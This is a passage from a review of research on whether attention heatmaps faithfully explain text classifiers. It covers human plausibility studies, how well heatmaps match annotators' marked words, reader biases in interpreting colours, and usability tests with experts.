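| Learned pruning gates | A gate that closes during further training | The head's role before the other heads adapted |

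Barbero and colleagues suggest the sink rate as a rough indicator of how active a layer is, but it can be misleading for a single head. If one token in 50 follows an apostrophe, the apostrophe head in Gemma puts an average weight of up to 0.98 on the start marker. The sink rate would count this head as a sink, even though it may work correctly whenever a token follows an apostrophe. A more informative measure is how often the head's output is large across all tokens.

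*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* cites 2025 work that used learned gates to distinguish heads that help from heads that interfere. The work found that a head's effect can depend on the context and the other heads. An experimenter would therefore have to remove groups of heads as well as single ones, and examine different kinds of text separately.

Overall accuracy can hide a loss on rare constructions. Suppose a group of heads acts only in sentences that contain a contrast with "but", which make up 210 of the 1,821 sentences in the SST test set. If removing those heads causes 20 additional errors in these sentences, accuracy falls by 9.5 points on them but by only 1.1 points overall.

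## What do people take from an attention heatmap?

Most of the tests described so far changed a classifier and recorded its predictions, without involving human readers. Other studies showed people heatmaps and tested whether a map looks right to them, whether it matches the words they would choose, or whether it helps them predict or correct the classifier. The same map can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a heatmap can persuade readers without being faithful.

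### Sensible maps from an unfaithful model

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained recurrent classifiers to identify one party's sentiment towards another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, the speaker's sentiment towards the collaborator is positive. In MPQA, one of their datasets, annotators had marked the words that express each opinion.

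One classifier learned its attention weights from the class labels alone. Zhong and colleagues call this attention "untrained", although its weights are not random. The other classifier had an extra loss that pulled its weights towards the marked words. Crowd workers compared the two classifiers' heatmaps for 200 sentences that both had classified correctly with a confidence above 0.5.

In about 700 judgements, workers found the trained attention map sensible 93.3% of the time and the untrained map 87.9%. When comparing the two, they preferred the trained map 34.7% of the time and the untrained map 18.0%, and called 47.3% of comparisons ties. The judgements aren't independent because several concern the same sentence, but the trained map's lead would still be about 3.3 standard errors if the sample size were taken as 200, the number of sentences.

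The trained weights nevertheless failed a faithfulness test. Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the classifier's confidence, then checked where that word ranked by attention. On average it ranked 17th, and the words above it received 0.688 of the attention. Workers had approved of more than nine in ten of this classifier's maps, even though its weights were a poor guide to its most influential word.

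Zhong and colleagues compare the 0.688 with a random baseline of 0.5, but that baseline is appropriate only when attention is spread almost evenly across the words. If one word in a 20-word sentence has 0.9 of the attention, then 19 times out of 20, the words ranked above a randomly picked word will hold at least 0.9 of the attention. The weights were poor at locating the influential word, but not necessarily worse than chance.

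The score for untrained attention may be high because ordinary training already leads attention to words that look relevant, or because workers accept almost any map as sensible. Zhong and colleagues included no random or shuffled map as a control, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

Vashishth and colleagues did include such a control. They mixed 100 examples that had learned weights with 100 that had shuffled weights, and annotators judged whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. The table gives results for IMDb reviews and for bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks.

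| Dataset and weights | Words judged relevant | Prediction correct | Prediction correct, words judged irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, learned | 84% | 91% | 11.5% |
| IMDb, shuffled | 12% | 84% | 74.5% |
| bAbI, learned | 98.5% | 98% | 1% |
| bAbI, shuffled | 22% | 24% | 14.5% |

The annotators rejected most shuffled maps, so leniency doesn't explain why they approved the learned ones. This makes it more likely that the untrained attention on MPQA also fell on words that look relevant. But the classifier got most IMDb reviews right even with the shuffled weights. Annotators can judge whether a word suits the class, but they can't tell whether the classifier needed it.

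Chance approval also depends on text length. If ten words in a 179-word review are relevant, three words picked at random include at least one of them 16% of the time. If three words in a 19-word sentence are relevant, the figure is 42%. A control from long reviews therefore can't replace one from short sentences.

With learned weights on IMDb, annotators judged the words relevant in 87% of correct predictions but only half of wrong ones, though the second figure is based on only about nine wrong predictions. The MPQA study used only correct predictions, which may have raised both of its scores.

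Mohankumar and colleagues asked fifteen computer science graduates to choose between heatmaps from an ordinary LSTM and the Diversity LSTM, which keeps its hidden states distinct from one another. The majority of three annotators decided each case. On Yelp, they preferred the Diversity LSTM's map overall in 72.3% of cases, and in 89.5% they judged it better at highlighting only important words. The second result fits the model's much lower attention to punctuation. But the better of two maps can still be poor. The annotators could skip a case but not declare a tie, so small differences could also produce a large majority.

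### Matching the words people mark

A heatmap can be compared with words that people marked before seeing it, so their reaction to the heatmap doesn't influence their choices. Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016) published a crowdsourced dataset for this kind of comparison in *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second dataset, GFBF, which records whether one party or event is good or bad for another. Its annotators marked fewer than two words per example on average. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", untrained attention focused on the target, Medicare, while trained attention focused on "hurt". The table gives the average attention rank of the marked word and of the word that most influenced the prediction.

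| Attention | Rank of marked word | Rank of influential word, correct predictions | Rank of influential word, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labels only | 8.00 | 8.46 | 8.71 |
| With 100 marked examples | 1.73 | 2.06 | 3.24 |
| With all marked examples | 1.55 | 2.02 | 2.68 |

Training on human choices made the attention more plausible on both GFBF and MPQA. It also made the attention more faithful on GFBF, but the weights remained unfaithful on MPQA. Accuracy in classifying the type of sentiment or effect rose from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA. The MPQA result shows that a classifier can become more accurate and its heatmap more convincing while its attention weights still mislead readers about its decisions.

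Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of MPQA's markings caused the difference. The markings average more than four words and include words that a classifier may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". The extra loss still pulls attention towards every marked word equally.

The choice of marking can also decide whether a map appears to match human judgement. Choi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More*, discuss the review "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick". To justify a negative label, an annotator could mark the first six words or only "crowded". Suppose a classifier puts 0.9 of its attention on "crowded" and 0.01 on each of the other ten words. The mismatch, measured as in Zhong and colleagues' extra loss, is KL(A‖α), where A spreads its weight evenly over the marked words:

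only "crowded" marked: log(1/0.9) = 0.11

six words marked: (5/6) log((1/6)/0.01) + (1/6) log((1/6)/0.9) = 2.06

The same heatmap matches one annotator's annotation almost perfectly and the other's poorly, although both annotators called the review negative for the same reason. Agreement scores from different datasets are therefore hard to compare unless their annotators followed similar instructions.

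### How readers misread the colours

Readers may misinterpret the colours in a heatmap. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words of short English reviews at random. Fifty crowd workers each saw 150 sentences and rated how important one word in each had been to a supposed sentiment classifier, on a scale from 1 to 7. Because no model produced the colours, any systematic difference in the ratings of equally coloured words had to come from the reader, the text or the display.

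Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. They were lower in longer sentences and higher for words with strong sentiment. One worker gave a coloured full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter. Some workers treated a very pale colour as different in kind from no colour, although the underlying scores differ only in degree.

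A German version of the study, with 25 participants and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. A third study used scores that a real explanation method had computed for a sentiment classifier. Word length still had an effect, but the effect of sentiment was not significant.

These biases could affect how people read heatmaps of negation and contrast. "Not" and "but" are short and carry little sentiment of their own, so readers may underrate them compared with an equally dark "terrible". They could also overlook heavy attention on full stops and other punctuation.

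Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that marking a word's neighbours changes how important the word appears. In a map with several steps, "not" could have the same weight in two rows but look more important in one because of the shading around it.

### Do heatmaps help people use a classifier?

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested heatmaps by having five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by type, such as systematic reviews and randomised trials. XLNet, a transformer, suggested a type for each article and gave its probability. The abstract appeared as plain text or with XLNet's attention weights shown as background colour, text brightness or a bar below each word. The weights came from the last layer, averaged over heads.

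After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the predicted probability had been. Average ratings for the highlighted words were about 3 at best, while those for the probability were above 4 for every type of article. The probability may have seemed useful partly because XLNet was usually right, with an average F1 score of 0.97. However, the probability indicates how confident the model is, not which words it used.

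For systematic reviews, the experts preferred background colour to bars, with average ratings of 2.58 and 1.75. Yet Schuff and colleagues found that bars removed the misleading effect of word length. People may therefore prefer a display that they read less accurately.

The experts rated their own performance highest and their frustration lowest when they had no highlights. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this was because the experts were used to plain text. This is weak evidence that highlights hinder readers, since there were only five participants and their ratings varied widely.

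Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared word highlights with written explanations of a classifier that detects fake reviews. The highlights came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network, and not from attention. The 166 participants found the written explanations easier to understand, more persuasive and more helpful for decisions. A language model wrote these explanations from prompts based on how people say they judge reviews, so an explanation could be convincing even if the classifier relied on other evidence.

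Both studies report how helpful people found the explanations, which is different from whether a heatmap helps someone predict or correct a classifier. That question has the least evidence of the three. Carvallo and colleagues don't report whether highlights made the experts more accurate, or whether the experts could predict XLNet's mistakes. An experimenter could test this by planting a known fault in a film-review classifier, such as reliance on an actor's name. Some participants would see real heatmaps, some shuffled ones, and some only the predictions. The experimenter would then count how many in each group found the fault.

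Correcting attention can improve a classifier, but this doesn't establish that heatmaps help people find problems, because the correction can be made without anyone inspecting a map. Choi and colleagues trained attention towards words from a sentiment lexicon or, for news, towards named entities. Their program then set the weight of each listed word to zero in turn, and lowered that word's target if the prediction hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 88.07% to 90.10% on IMDb and from 86.04% to 89.13% on 20 Newsgroups.

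### Diagnosing extra steps by eye

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) says that researchers often evaluate attention by inspecting the weights. According to the survey, this can reveal a fault if the model focuses on parts of the input that someone knows are the wrong ones. For a classifier with several attention steps, there is usually no record of which word the second step should attend to.

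*Improving Review Representations with User Attention and Product Attention for Sentiment Classification* (2018) illustrates the usual practice. Its classifier has one attention distribution for the reviewer's preferences and another for the product's characteristics, and the paper shows heatmaps of both for a few Yelp reviews. In "we love the ambiance and how cool this place is", user attention is highest on "love" and product attention on "cool". The paper concludes from the maps that the model captures both kinds of information. But the maps would also make sense with the labels swapped, since "love" praises the place and "cool" expresses the reviewer's taste.

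The few maps that Tutek and Šnajder chose to print for IRAM have similar limits. If only 5% of sentences produced a given pattern, someone looking through 100 maps would have a 99% chance of finding an example. Lin and colleagues avoided this selection by picking their tweet at random, but one random map with repeated rows shows only, at 95% confidence, that at least 5% of texts have them. If 20 random maps all had repeated rows, that lower limit would rise to 86%.

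Readers can see that rows in a heatmap repeat more easily than they can judge what the rows mean. They can notice that the same word is dark in three rows without deciding whether it is relevant. To judge by eye whether one step attends to praise and the next to criticism, they would need to see real heatmaps mixed with ones that divide the same words between steps at random, without knowing which is which.
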